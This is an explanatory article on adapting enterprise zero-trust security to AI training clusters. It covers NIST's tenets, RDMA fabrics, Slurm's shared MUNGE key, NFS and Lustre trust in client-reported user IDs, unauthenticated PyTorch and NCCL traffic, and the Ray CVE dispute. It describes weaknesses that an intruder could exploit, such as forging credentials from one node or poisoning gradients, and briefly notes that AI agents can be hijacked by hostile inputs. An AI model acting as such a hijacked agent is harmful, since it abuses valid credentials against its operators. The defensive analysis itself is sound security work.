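# Adapting enterprise zero-trust architecture to AI training clusters

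## What zero trust means and how a training cluster is built

Zero trust is a security model in which a user's location on the network doesn't grant them access. Whether a request comes from headquarters or a hotel, the system checks the user's identity, the device and its condition, and whether policy allows the request. Companies and government agencies developed the model for office computing, with its employees, laptops, mail servers and databases.

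An AI training cluster is a set of servers, each usually holding several graphics processors (GPUs), connected by a very fast internal network so that they can work as one machine to train a model. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model. Operators so have good reason to want strict access control, and zero trust is the best-known candidate. How much of it carries over depends on the details of both zero trust and the cluster.

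### From the firewall to zero trust

During the 1990s, organisations came to protect their networks at the edge. A firewall filtered traffic at the boundary, and remote staff connected through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel through that boundary. Inside, machines mostly accepted each other's traffic, so an intruder who got past the boundary could move from machine to machine, which security people call lateral movement. This weakness was known. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) traces the standard image for it to 1990, when Bill Cheswick described the internet gateway he had built for AT&T as a crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre.

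In 2003 a group of security chiefs from large companies, most of them based in Britain, founded the Jericho Forum to campaign against this arrangement, and by 2004 its work had made the idea publicly known as de-perimeterisation. Paul Simmonds, one of the founders, told Spencer and Pizio that in the 1990s the drug company AstraZeneca had 137,000 active network addresses inside its perimeter and about 2,500 undocumented firewall rules. Contractors needed to get in and staff needed to get out, and each need meant another hole in the perimeter. The Forum proposed shrinking the perimeter to fit around a single asset. The US Department of Defense was then working on a similar idea called Black Core, which used end-to-end encryption.

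The name "zero trust" came from John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) based its case on the threat from insiders. In one example, a crime ring offered $60 per credit report to Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker at a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. Cummings left the job in 2000, but the thefts continued until 2002 from a laptop he had programmed in advance, and about 30,000 identities were stolen. Kindervag proposed dropping the distinction between a trusted internal network and an untrusted external one. He argued that organisations should secure all access wherever it starts, grant the least privilege that the work needs, and inspect and log all traffic. Little of this was new, and Kindervag credits the Jericho Forum in a footnote, but the name stuck and vendors used it to sell products.

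Google showed that a very large company could run this way. It started its programme, called BeyondCorp, after a 2010 hack on its systems (SiliconANGLE, 2018). *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes the central change, which is that access depends only on the user and the device, not on whether the user is inside a Google building. Staff in the building connect to a network that resembles the outside internet. Every internal application sits behind a proxy, a server that receives requests on the application's behalf and can be reached from the open internet. An engineer reaches the code-review tool the same way from a desk or a coffee shop, without a VPN.

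Ward and Beyer follow such a request step by step. The laptop presents an identifying certificate that only devices in Google's inventory can obtain. The proxy does not recognise the user, so it redirects the browser to a sign-on page, where the engineer logs in with two factors and receives a short-lived token. The proxy then checks that the engineer belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is a managed device in good standing, and that both have a high enough trust level. If any check fails, the proxy denies the request. It repeats the checks on every request, even after the engineer has logged in.

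A device's trust level can also change. A second paper, *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), describes an inventory service that draws on more than 15 data sources and rates each device again whenever its state changes. A laptop that lacks a critical patch may reach only the servers that can repair it, and a stolen one can lose all access. Changes typically reached the gateways in less than a second. The system required careful record-keeping, because a typing error in an asset record could lock out a legitimate machine.

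### The seven tenets

By the late 2010s the term covered a good many products and designs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, gave it a common definition in August 2020, nine months before a presidential order told federal agencies to plan for adopting it. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, wrote the document, which people in the field usually cite by its number, SP 800-207. At its core are seven tenets. In plain words:

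1. Everything that holds data or does computing counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication needs protection, wherever it starts. A request from inside the company network has to meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. A requester gets access to one resource for one session, with the fewest privileges that the task needs. Permission for one resource does not open the next.
4. The decision depends on current conditions. These include the identity of the user or service, the software and the state of the device, and they may include behaviour, the time of day or reports of an attack in progress.
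5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security of all its own equipment and trusts none of it by default. A machine with a known flaw may lose access.
6. Checks come before access and continue during it. A time limit, a request for something new or an odd pattern of activity can each trigger another check.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its equipment, its traffic and its access requests, and uses it to improve the policy.

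The third tenet allows a requester to have been evaluated "sometime recently" rather than immediately before the session. Under the sixth, the frequency of repeated checks depends on a balance between security, availability, usability and cost. Rose and colleagues also call the tenets an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach.

### One request to an HR database

Three components carry out these tenets. For example, when an employee tries to open the human resources database from a company laptop, a small program on the laptop, called the agent, intercepts the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.

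The policy engine decides whether to grant access based on the employee's identity and privileges, how the laptop's condition compares with the expected state recorded in the inventory, the requirements set by the database's owners (such as a second login factor), and current threat intelligence. Some engines require every criterion to be met, while others compare a weighted score with a threshold. The engine logs its decision, and the policy administrator carries it out. If access is granted, the administrator sets up a channel between the agent on the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database, for instance by supplying a network address and a session key. Encrypted data then flows through the channel.

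The agent and the gateway together form the policy enforcement point (PEP), which opens, monitors and closes the connection. The policy engine and the policy administrator form the policy decision point (PDP). The PDP and the PEP communicate over a control plane, which is logically separate from the data plane that carries the employee's work.

The connection ends when the employee finishes, the session times out, or the employee fails to log in again when prompted. It can also end because of what the employee does. Rose and colleagues give the example of an HR worker who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day and one day opens more than 100. The worker has permission to open every one of those records, so an engine can raise an alert only if it keeps a history of each user instead of evaluating each request alone.

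The location of the enforcement point matters as much as the quality of the access decision. NIST gives the example of an airport, where passengers go through a security checkpoint and then mix with crew and staff in the terminal, where everyone is treated as trusted. The boarding area is an implicit trust zone, NIST's term for the area behind the last enforcement point, where everything has the same level of trust. The checkpoint cannot apply further rules to anything that happens behind it, so NIST recommends making the zone as small as possible and placing the checkpoint as close as possible to what it protects. The gateway in the HR example leaves a zone containing only one database. If the same gateway were at the entrance to a whole data centre, which NIST also allows and calls enclave-based deployment, the zone would include everything in the building.

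NIST's model calls the requester a "subject", which can be a person, an application or a service. A workload identity is a credential that an organisation issues to a job or service instead of to a person. It lets the policy engine give a training job different rights from those of the engineer who started it.

Machines that run without a user present also need a way to prove their condition. Attestation provides this through a signed report, rooted in the machine's hardware, of the firmware and software it is running. A policy engine can compare the report with a list of approved versions before granting the machine any access.

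### The parts of a training cluster

A training cluster is a kind of supercomputer, and NIST lists training AI models among the uses of supercomputers. Its guide to securing them, SP 800-223, *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), divides the machine into four zones. Builders of real systems have since adopted this division.

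| Zone | What it contains | Who reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, data transfer nodes, web portals | Users and administrators, from outside networks |
| Management | Scheduler, configuration database, identity services, logs | Administrators, through extra controls; users can only send commands to the scheduler |
| Computing | Compute nodes and the fabric between them | Users' jobs, after the scheduler has placed them |
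| Data storage | Parallel file system, archives | Running jobs; users, by way of the access zone |

Only the access zone connects directly to the outside. Its login nodes are ordinary servers where users get a command line, and its data transfer nodes move large files in and out. Administrators also enter through the access zone, but they reach the management zone through a second barrier, such as a bastion host (a hardened server that is the only way in) or a VPN with its own login.

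The compute nodes do the training. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a modest cluster of 63 servers with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs each, 504 GPUs in all, that spent months of 2025 training a model with 102 billion parameters. Sixty of the servers ran the training and three were spares.

Three separate networks connected the machines in Lablup's cluster. The fabric, the high-speed network between nodes, was InfiniBand, with eight 400-gigabit-per-second ports on every server. The second network connected the nodes to storage at 200 gigabits per second. The third was plain Ethernet for management, which administrators and their software use to configure and monitor the nodes. Lablup says the networks were separate because each kind of traffic would otherwise slow the others down.

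These fabrics rely on remote direct memory access (RDMA), which saves time on every transfer by letting a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system.

Storage looks different from an office file server. A parallel file system such as Lustre spreads each large file over many storage servers, so that thousands of processes can read and write at once, and it presents the result to every node as one directory tree. On the 316-node cluster at Lincoln Laboratory that *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) used, every node mounts the central Lustre system. (That cluster has two GPUs per node and a 25-gigabit Ethernet link, so the hardware varies a good deal even where the layout does not.)

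### One training job, from login to checkpoint

An engineer who wants to train a model connects to a login node and proves who they are, preferably with more than one factor. The training data arrives through a data transfer node. The engineer then writes a short script stating how many nodes the job needs, for how long, and what program to run, and submits it to the scheduler, usually Slurm or Kubernetes. Other tenants often share the cluster. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose developers submitted training runs to Slurm under dedicated accounts, with service levels that determined which jobs could displace others.

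When enough nodes are free, the scheduler assigns them and starts the program on each, acting on the engineer's behalf. The nodes all load the software and starting files from shared storage at once. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that when a job starts on 512 nodes, the load can pile up on a few storage servers unless the files are spread across enough of them.

Then the training loop begins, and with it the constant traffic between nodes. Each step works through a batch of text. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model a batch was 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens (word fragments), about 34 million tokens. No single GPU could handle that, so the job divides the batch among groups of GPUs. In the simplest arrangement every worker has a copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own share of the text. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, which gives the direction and the amount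 by which that weight should change. All workers then have to apply the same change, or their copies would drift apart:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $g_i$ for the gradient from worker $i$, $N$ for the number of workers and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. (Optimisers used in practice do more with the average, but they start from it.) The sum causes the traffic between workers, because each worker needs the gradients from all the others to compute the next weights, and it cannot begin the next step without those weights. An operation called all-reduce computes the sum and sends it to every worker.

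At two bytes per number, a model with 102 billion parameters produces a full set of gradients of about 204 gigabytes at every training step. The eight ports on one of Lablup's servers carry a combined 400 gigabytes per second, so sending one set would take about half a second. Real jobs hide much of that delay by splitting the model and overlapping communication with computation. But splitting the model also creates traffic, because GPUs that hold different parts of the same layer have to pass intermediate results to each other within a step. Lablup's cluster kept that traffic inside each server, on NVLink, an even faster connection between neighbouring GPUs.

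One slow node therefore holds up all the others. Lablup cites a study by Wu and colleagues of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, where 59% of large jobs had at least one component that kept working but too slowly. Those jobs finished about 35% late on average. A node that fails outright can stop the job completely, and this happens often in large clusters. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, or roughly one every three hours.

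At intervals the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimiser's state, to shared storage, so that a failure loses hours of work at most. The *K2-Horizon* runs did this about every 250 steps, with the processes writing their own pieces in parallel. The largest model's pre-training ran for 450,000 steps and so produced about 1,800 checkpoints. The developers deleted most of them as they went, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps for evaluation. A scheduled job also copied finished checkpoints to Amazon S3, a commercial storage service outside the cluster.

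After a failure, the job restarts from the last checkpoint. On Lablup's cluster, the management software could do this without anyone logging in. It removed the faulty server from the pool, added a spare and restarted the program, which read the saved weights back from storage. If the restart failed, the software tried again, typically after 11 minutes.

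## Enterprise assumptions that do not hold in a training cluster

*Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design* (2024) describes the typical supercomputer design as a trusted network domain, inside which programs run at close to the full speed of the hardware. Zero trust is supposed to replace this kind of arrangement. Rose and colleagues list ten requirements for a network that supports zero trust, and comparing a training cluster with each one shows where it fits the enterprise model and where it doesn't.

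| | Requirement | In a training cluster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Devices have basic network connectivity | Every node does | Holds |
| 2 | The organisation can identify its own devices and knows their condition | It owns all the nodes and configures them centrally | Holds |
| 3 | The organisation can observe all traffic | Fabric traffic bypasses the operating system | Fails in part |
| 4 | Nobody can reach a resource except through a PEP | True from outside, false between nodes | Fails outright inside |
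| 5 | Control plane and data plane are separate | Separate management network, but compute nodes connect to it too | Fails in part |
| 6 | Devices can reach a PEP | Users reach the login nodes | Holds |
| 7 | All business traffic passes through a PEP | Gradients pass through none | Fails outright |
| 8 | Remote devices need not cross the company network first | The cluster is in one place, with one entrance | Can be reinterpreted |
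| 9 | Decision services scale with load | Depends on what counts as a request | Can be reinterpreted |
| 10 | Policy can keep some devices away from some PEPs | Operators can restrict logins by device or place | Holds |

A cluster can meet requirement 2 more easily than most offices can. NIST wants an organisation to recognise its devices by credentials it has issued rather than by network addresses, which an attacker can fake. The operator still has to issue those credentials, but a cluster has no visitors' laptops or employees' phones, and Guo and colleagues describe a scheduled process that compares every node with a central configuration database.

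Requirement 8 is meant to let a travelling employee open cloud-hosted email without first connecting to the head office network. A cluster's GPUs and storage sit in the same building, so the nearest equivalent is letting an engineer reach the login node without first joining the company VPN.

### Why RDMA traffic is hard to inspect

On an ordinary server, the natural place to observe traffic is the kernel, the core of the operating system. To send data, a program hands it to the kernel, which divides it into packets and passes them to the network card. The kernel on the receiving machine reassembles the data and delivers it. Because every byte goes through the kernel, firewall rules, access controls and monitoring software can all act there.

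When a job that uses RDMA starts, each process registers part of its memory with the network card and opens connections to the processes it will exchange data with. The kernel helps with this setup but takes no part in the transfers that follow. In a one-sided write, the receiving program doesn't run any code either. Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoCE BALBOA* that a transfer that bypasses the operating system also bypasses its security features and access controls. RDMA has some safeguards, such as memory keys and packet sequence numbers, but the paper cites earlier work in which researchers hijacked existing RDMA connections fairly easily.

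Operators accept this because RDMA is much faster. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026) measured 37.2 gigabits per second with RDMA on a 40-gigabit link, compared with 21.6 with TCP, the internet's usual transport protocol. Latency was 0.74 microseconds with RDMA and 8.95 with TCP.

Some observation is still possible. On an Ethernet fabric, RDMA usually runs over RoCE v2, a protocol that wraps each message in ordinary internet packets, and *The Life of a Token* (2026) notes that standard tools can inspect these packets. Heer and colleagues built an experimental network card that runs a machine-learning packet inspector at 100 gigabits per second. But one of Lablup's servers has 32 times that capacity. At full rate, its 60 training servers would together send 24 terabytes a second, or about 86 petabytes an hour, so recording all the traffic is not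 feasible. Traffic between GPUs in the same server travels over NVLink and never reaches a network.

Requirement 3 does allow for packets whose contents an organisation cannot read. Rose and colleagues expect some, possibly most, of the traffic on an office network to be opaque to analysis tools, and they fall back on metadata such as the source, destination and time of each connection.

Metadata may well be more useful on a cluster than in an office, because the same nodes exchange similar volumes of data at every training step. A node that contacts an unfamiliar address should therefore stand out. Reading the contents would add little, since gradients and stolen weights are both long lists of numbers.

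### No gateway between the nodes

A cluster meets requirement 4 fairly well for outside connections, because they can reach only the access zone. Even in that zone, operators make exceptions for speed. Guo and colleagues report that data transfer nodes often sit in a "Science DMZ", a part of the network set aside for large transfers, because a conventional firewall would slow the transfers down.

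The requirement fails completely between nodes. A node in a job can write directly to the memory its peers have opened to it, with no gateway in between, and the communication software mostly trusts whichever peers connect. Requirement 7 fails for the same reason. Exchanging gradients is the cluster's main activity, and that traffic doesn't pass through a PEP, so the fabric is one large implicit trust zone in NIST's terms.

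Storage does have an enforcement point, but on most parallel file systems it is the operating system of the node that mounts the files, according to Guo and colleagues. This is like letting the employee's laptop in the HR example decide which records the employee may read. An intruder who takes over the node's operating system controls the permission check, and a rogue machine that mounts the file system controls all the data on it.

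Requirement 5 is the separation of control and data planes. Many clusters go beyond logical separation and have a separate physical network for management, but compute nodes need services from the management zone, so they connect to that network as well as to the fabric. The scheduler is also a privileged program that acts on behalf of users, and an attacker who compromises it may gain its privileges. Physical separation gives little protection when full administrator rights on one compute node amount to the same rights on every machine in the cluster, which Guo and colleagues warn can happen, depending on the configuration.

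### Checking every message or every connection

Whether the decision services can keep up with the load (requirement 9) depends on what counts as a request. Indiviglio, Bewtra and Lee, in *Zero Trust in HPC Centers*, a discussion session at a supercomputing conference, asked how a centre could authorise each request in an MPI job without an unacceptable slowdown. (MPI is a standard that lets programs on many nodes exchange messages.)

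An illustrative sum shows what happens if "each request" means each message. Suppose that 10,000 GPUs each send 1,000 messages a second, and that the PDP needs one millisecond of processor time for each decision:

$$10{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \text{ per second} \times 0.001 \text{ seconds} = 10{,}000$$

The checks would keep one processor core per GPU constantly busy. The delay would be a bigger problem than the cost of the cores, because each message would have to wait for its decision. A one-millisecond wait is more than 1,000 times the 0.74 microseconds that Bångsbo and colleagues measured for RDMA.

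Suppose the PDP checks connections instead. The GPUs sit in 1,000 nodes, and each node communicates with ten peers, so the PDP must make 10,000 decisions at the start of the job. A single core could make them in ten seconds. Even if the job failed and restarted every three hours, as Meta's did on average, the PDP would repeat only ten seconds of work each time.

Checking each connection instead of each message matters far more than making the policy engine faster. It reduces the number of decisions in a day from 864 billion to 10,000, plus another 10,000 for each restart. Even if the policy engine were 100 times as fast, checking every message would still occupy 100 cores and delay each message by ten microseconds, over ten times as long as the transfer itself.

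NIST's third tenet calls for access to be granted per session, and an operator can treat a connection, or even a whole job, as the session. Nothing then checks the individual messages. If an intruder takes over a node an hour into the job, the node keeps its connections until something closes them.

Requests also arrive less evenly than in an office, where the flow is fairly steady during the working day. A cluster may send almost none for hours and then thousands at once, while all the GPUs wait for the answers. The operator has to size the service for that burst.

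### What encryption costs

NIST's second tenet calls for protecting all communication, but RDMA has no encryption of its own, and a program can't simply add TLS, the encryption that websites use. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) explains that TLS would need the kernel in the path, so the network card has to encrypt the traffic, using a hardware protocol such as Google's PSP.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares model training with and without NVIDIA's confidential computing mode on a single server with eight B200 GPUs. The mode encrypts traffic over NVLink and between the GPUs and the main processor. With encryption, a training step for a 41-billion-parameter model using 16-bit arithmetic took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13% longer. A mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters took 11% longer.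 All of the slowdown came from communication, not from the GPUs' calculations.

Confidential mode could add more overhead to traffic between servers, though Asad and Grunseid did not measure this. On their system, the mode prevents network cards from reading GPU memory directly, so data has to go through the CPUs at both ends.

The number of messages also affects how much encryption slows training. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) emulated the encryption in software on four GPUs, which made training the language model GPT-2 XL 41.6 times slower. Packing the gradients into fewer, larger transfers reduced the slowdown to a factor of about three. The B200 results show that dedicated hardware performs far better, so these figures don't indicate how much a current cluster would slow down.

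### Assumptions behind the requirements

The enterprise model also assumes an office setting in which a person makes each request, an assumption that NIST's ten requirements leave mostly unstated. On a cluster, the engineer logs in once, and the scheduler, the training program and the restart software then act without anyone present to supply a second login factor if the PDP requires one.

This assumption can be reinterpreted, because a job can make requests under its own workload identity. Indiviglio and colleagues raise the practical problem of managing these identities for services, jobs and containers (packaged programs) across thousands of short-lived nodes.

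Verifying a program's identity may also establish little about what the program is doing. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which covers AI agents on supercomputers, points out that an attacker can hijack a correctly authenticated agent by feeding it hostile inputs. The agent then acts outside its task with a credential that is still valid.

Enterprise zero trust also assumes that sessions are short, while a training job can hold the same connections open for weeks. This assumption fails only in part, because the policy decision point can repeat its checks during the job. However, cutting off one node may stop all the others.

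Least privilege depends on resources being distinct. A company can give an employee access to the HR database but not to the financial accounts. The workers in a training job, though, depend on each other's gradients at every step, so an operator can't withhold anything from one worker without breaking the job. Splitting the model leaves each GPU with only part of the weights, but the parts still can't run without each other. The assumption therefore fails within a job but holds between jobs, which usually have no reason to exchange traffic, so the job is a sensible unit to protect on the fabric. Files in storage can also be distinct resources, and Guo and colleagues recommend encrypting them separately for each user or group where possible, so that even a system administrator can't read them without the key.

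The enterprise model also works best when the organisation can list its approved software versions in advance. Researchers on a cluster regularly change and recompile their own programs, and teams share the results. Each program can bring in a lot of third-party code. Guo and colleagues mention one data-mining package with 150 dependencies and warn that a container can hide vulnerable software from some auditing tools.

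The assumption that a device's software can be checked against an approved list holds for only part of the software on a training node. The firmware, drivers and operating system change slowly and are much the same on every node of a given type, so an operator can check them more easily than the software on a fleet of office laptops. The training code that runs on top of them may change several times a day. An operator can record exactly which version a job ran, but this doesn't mean that anyone approved that version.

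In NIST's standard example, each device runs a security agent. An operator can install one on a compute node, but Guo and colleagues caution that most such tools are designed for stand-alone machines. Some stop working when a node uses remote storage instead of its own disk, and malware scanners for single computers are too slow for petabytes of files. NIST has since relaxed for supercomputers some of its standard controls.

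Timing is also a problem because the nodes in a training job wait for each other. Suppose an agent pauses each of 1,000 nodes for one second an hour to run a scan. The job loses only one second an hour if all the nodes pause together, but it can lose up to 1,000 seconds, more than a quarter of its time, if they pause at different times. An operator can therefore run agents on a cluster by scheduling their scans to run simultaneously, which is unnecessary in an office. Even then, an agent in the node's operating system would miss the RDMA traffic, so this assumption also fails in part.

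## Trust built into cluster software and firmware

How far an intruder gets from one compromised node depends on what the software and firmware on the other machines accept as proof of identity. In *A Secure Workflow for Shared HPC Systems*, Nolte, Sarmiento Sabater and colleagues assume that an attacker already has root, the Linux administrator account, on one node that users can reach. They consider this realistic because supercomputer users typically work directly on the node's operating system, with no virtual machine in between, so a single flaw in the kernel's very large codebase can be enough to give an attacker root.

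Much of the trust described below comes from decisions to favour speed. At a conference covered in Dark Reading's *Security Is a Second-Class Citizen in High-Performance Computing* (2022), Rickey Gregg, who managed cybersecurity for the US Defense Department's supercomputing programme, recalled learning that spending on security took money away from performance. Some administrators in the audience said that adding their own security tools would breach their vendor contracts.

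Some of this trust is a default setting that an operator can change. In other cases, a stronger option exists, but few sites enable it, usually because it is new or takes a lot of work to run. The rest is part of the design, so an operator can only limit how far a compromise spreads.

### One key on every Slurm node

The Slurm scheduler traditionally relies on a service called MUNGE to establish who sent a request. When an engineer submits a job, the submit command requests a credential from the MUNGE service on the login node. The service puts the engineer's numeric user ID and group ID into a message, encrypts it with a secret key, and adds a code that exposes any alteration. The machine that receives the request passes the credential to its own MUNGE service, which decodes it with the same key. Each credential expires after a set time, and the receiving service records the ones it has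 received, so nobody can use one twice on the same machine.

MUNGE works this way, according to the project's overview, because the user has already logged in at the login node, so the compute nodes only need a reliable way to learn who that user is. An older method forwarded the identity over remote-shell connections, which required root privileges and used up a limited supply of reserved network ports. The receiving program still couldn't check that the identity was genuine. MUNGE solved all of these problems and scales well.

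Every machine needs the key, including every compute node, so an intruder with root on one node can read it and produce a valid credential for any user. Nolte and colleagues point out that an intruder with this access can submit jobs under any user ID, and so reach nodes that the scheduler has reserved for another group.

The number of copies makes this worse. Suppose that each of 1,000 nodes has a one-in-1,000 chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy of the key leaks is then

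$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

Real nodes run nearly identical software, so their risks aren't independent and the true figure could be lower. But a flaw that exposes one node probably exposes all of them.

A MUNGE flaw disclosed in February 2026 meant that an attacker might not even need root. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-25506* (2026) describes how a local attacker could extract key material from the service's memory and then impersonate any user, including root, to every service that relies on MUNGE. The flaw affected all versions from 0.5 to 0.5.17. A security audit found it, and the notice published by Openwall (2026) reported no sign of exploitation.

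Wickberg, NVIDIA's director of system software for Slurm, told administrators to treat the flaw as seriously as one that gives a local user root, because most Slurm installations trust MUNGE. He advised them to install the fix and restart the service on all nodes at once. If they did this promptly, he did not recommend replacing the key, because that cannot be done safely while the cluster is running. Dunlap, MUNGE's maintainer, gave stricter advice in *CVE-2026-25506*, telling sites to schedule a maintenance window and generate new keys after patching.

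Dunlap's advice is safer for a cluster with many users, because the patch does nothing about a key that somebody has already copied. It also means stopping a training job that may have been running for weeks. (Wickberg did allow that sites worried about a stolen key might want to replace it.)

Slurm has had its own alternative to MUNGE since version 23.11. It was not affected by the flaw, and it makes replacing keys much easier. According to Slurm's *Authentication Plugins*, a site running version 24.05 or later can list several keys in one file, each with an optional expiry date, and load a new one without restarting the whole cluster at once. Moving a cluster from MUNGE to the new system is harder, because the operator must stop all running jobs or let them finish, then shut down every Slurm service.

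However, the new system still puts a shared key on every node. The documentation requires a signing method called HS256, which uses the same key to create and check credentials, so any machine that can verify a credential can also forge one. A public-key signature would avoid this, because the key that verifies a signature can't create one. For now, both of Slurm's systems use a shared key by design. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, uses the newer system in its supercomputing software, and Ubuntu's *Cryptography and authentication* confirms that all Slurm nodes in a cluster share one key.

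MUNGE remains the usual choice, and Slurm's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* lists it as the default. Slurm 26.05, released in May 2026, made it possible to leave MUNGE out, but *Changes in 26.05.0rc1* notes that the packages still install it unless the administrator chooses otherwise.

Slurm can also encrypt the traffic between its own services with TLS. *TLS*, by Slurm's developer SchedMD, describes a setup in which the controller and the accounting database each have their own certificate and private key, all issued under a common authority. Compute nodes can also have their own certificates, and Slurm's *TLS Certificate Manager* describes how a site can issue and renew these automatically. This is much closer to the zero-trust model, since each machine proves its own identity and an operator can replace one certificate without changing the others. But a site configures TLS separately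 from user authentication, so the shared key remains, and anyone who holds it can still forge a user's identity.

TLS is off unless a site configures it, and early users had trouble. Slurm's certificate manager arrived in version 25.05, and SchedMD's *Slurm versions 25.05.1 and 24.11.6 are now available* lists fixes for "many issues" with it. In *How to make TLS and PMIx v4 work together?*, a question from an administrator at the University of Manitoba, Shamov (2025) describes jobs whose processes could no longer contact each other after the site turned TLS on. Such a failure stops all useful work on a training cluster, so an operator might leave TLS off.

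Nolte and colleagues designed a method for running sensitive jobs without relying on the shared key. The user signs the job script on their own laptop with a private key that never goes onto the cluster. Slurm schedules the job as usual, but the secure node checks the signature against the user's public key before it runs anything. An intruder with root on another node can still submit a job under the user's ID, but can't sign it. The method needs an isolated group of secure nodes with extra software, and it assumes that both the user's laptop and the server that supplies the nodes' operating systems are safe.

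### File servers that accept a reported user ID

The file systems have a similar weakness, and usually do not even require a shared key. The Network File System (NFS), which many clusters use for home directories, dates from the 1980s, when one organisation typically administered all the workstations on a network. In its traditional mode, the client machine sends a numeric user ID with each request and the server accepts it. Lustre also accepts the user ID sent by the client by default.

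This is why, as Guo and colleagues observed, the operating system of the node that mounts the files enforces the permissions. Most servers can apply a setting called root squash, which removes root's special rights from requests made by root. Nolte and colleagues consider it a weak defence, because an intruder with root can switch to another user's ID. They conclude that a site should treat everything on a file system mounted by the compromised node as exposed.

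NFS and Lustre have had stronger options for years. With Kerberos, a central service issues each user a ticket that expires, and the file server checks the ticket instead of accepting a user ID number. Both can also use Kerberos to protect requests from alteration and encrypt them. An intruder on one node could then use the tickets on that node, but not those of every user on the cluster.

Kerberos suits people who log in each morning better than jobs that run for weeks. A training job needs a valid ticket the whole time, so the site has to renew tickets without a user present and distribute them to thousands of nodes. If renewal fails, the job can't save its next checkpoint. Kerberos servers are common in offices, but this extra work has kept Kerberos from becoming routine on clusters.

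Lustre has two options that require less work. One, called nodemap, sorts client machines into groups by network address and applies separate rules to each group. It can translate a group's user IDs, treat unknown users as one account with no privileges, or show the group only one part of the directory tree. The operator could let one team's nodes see only that team's files, so that even root on those nodes could not request any others. But nodemap on its own relies on network addresses, which a hostile machine may be able to fake.

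Lustre's shared-key option can make a machine prove that it belongs to a nodemap group. The operator gives the group's machines a secret key and ties that key to the group. The option can also encrypt traffic. Unlike Kerberos, the shared key identifies machines, not people, so the server still accepts the user IDs that an authorised machine reports. An intruder who takes over a node can therefore reach all the files open to that node's group.

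Combining nodemap with shared keys would make a large difference on a cluster that several teams share, because it limits an intruder to one team's data. It does much less for a laboratory that devotes its whole cluster to a single model. The nodes in that job need the checkpoints to restart, so a compromised node is authorized to read the most valuable files on the system.

Many clusters also keep compilers, libraries and other tools on shared storage so that every node can load the same versions. Nolte and colleagues warn that an intruder with root access might tamper with these files and so spread the attack to other nodes that load them. Their secure nodes therefore load software only from their own system image. The server that distributes those images needs even stronger protection, since a change there would reach every machine. Nolte and colleagues place it behind the administrators'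 own login node and require a second authentication step.

### PyTorch and NCCL inside the job

Once a training job starts, its processes have to find each other. In PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, each process records its address in a small shared store on one of the nodes and reads the other processes' addresses from it. PyTorch then usually uses NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, for the heavy traffic that follows, including the gradients.

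According to PyTorch's security policy, its distributed features are intended for internal communication only. For performance reasons, they have no authorisation and send messages unencrypted. Anyone who can reach a distributed PyTorch program over the network may be able to run code with the privileges of the user who started it.

NCCL makes a similar assumption. One process generates an identifier, and the training program passes it to the others, which use it to join the group. NCCL has no users or permissions, and it leaves encryption to the underlying hardware. NVIDIA's guide to the library treats a firewall between nodes mainly as an obstacle and explains how to choose a range of ports to open in it.

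The design makes sense if you think of the job as one program running on many machines. One part of a program doesn't normally need a password to call another. But the design also relies on the network to keep everyone else out. If two tenants' jobs can reach each other over the network, an attacker who compromises one can use it to compromise the other. An operator can prevent this without changing the software by giving each job or tenant its own isolated network.

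Isolation doesn't protect a training job from a compromised node within it. The training update rule averages every worker's gradient with equal weight and doesn't limit how large a gradient can be. Even with 1,000 workers, one false gradient can determine the direction of the update if it is thousands of times larger than the others. Many training programs cap the size of the averaged update, which limits how far the model moves in one step, but they don't check whether each worker's gradient is genuine.

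Dangerous defaults can be changed, as PyTorch's were. Loading a checkpoint in its standard file format could run instructions contained in the file, so anyone able to alter a checkpoint might be able to take over the machine that opened it. PyTorch already had a safer mode that accepts only the kinds of data that weights require, and version 2.6 made it the default in January 2025. Developers whose programs depended on the old behaviour had to turn it on explicitly, and some programs broke. The safer mode does not prevent someone from altering the weights themselves.

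### The dispute over Ray

Ray is an open-source framework that runs Python programs across many machines. Teams use it to prepare data and to coordinate reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. For most of its history, Ray ran programs submitted by anyone who could connect to it.

In November 2023 the security firm Bishop Fox reported this as a vulnerability, which became CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed four other flaws that researchers had reported around the same time, but it disputed this one. It argued that Ray is meant to run code and that the documentation already told users to keep Ray inside a strictly controlled network. The official CVE entry includes this objection.

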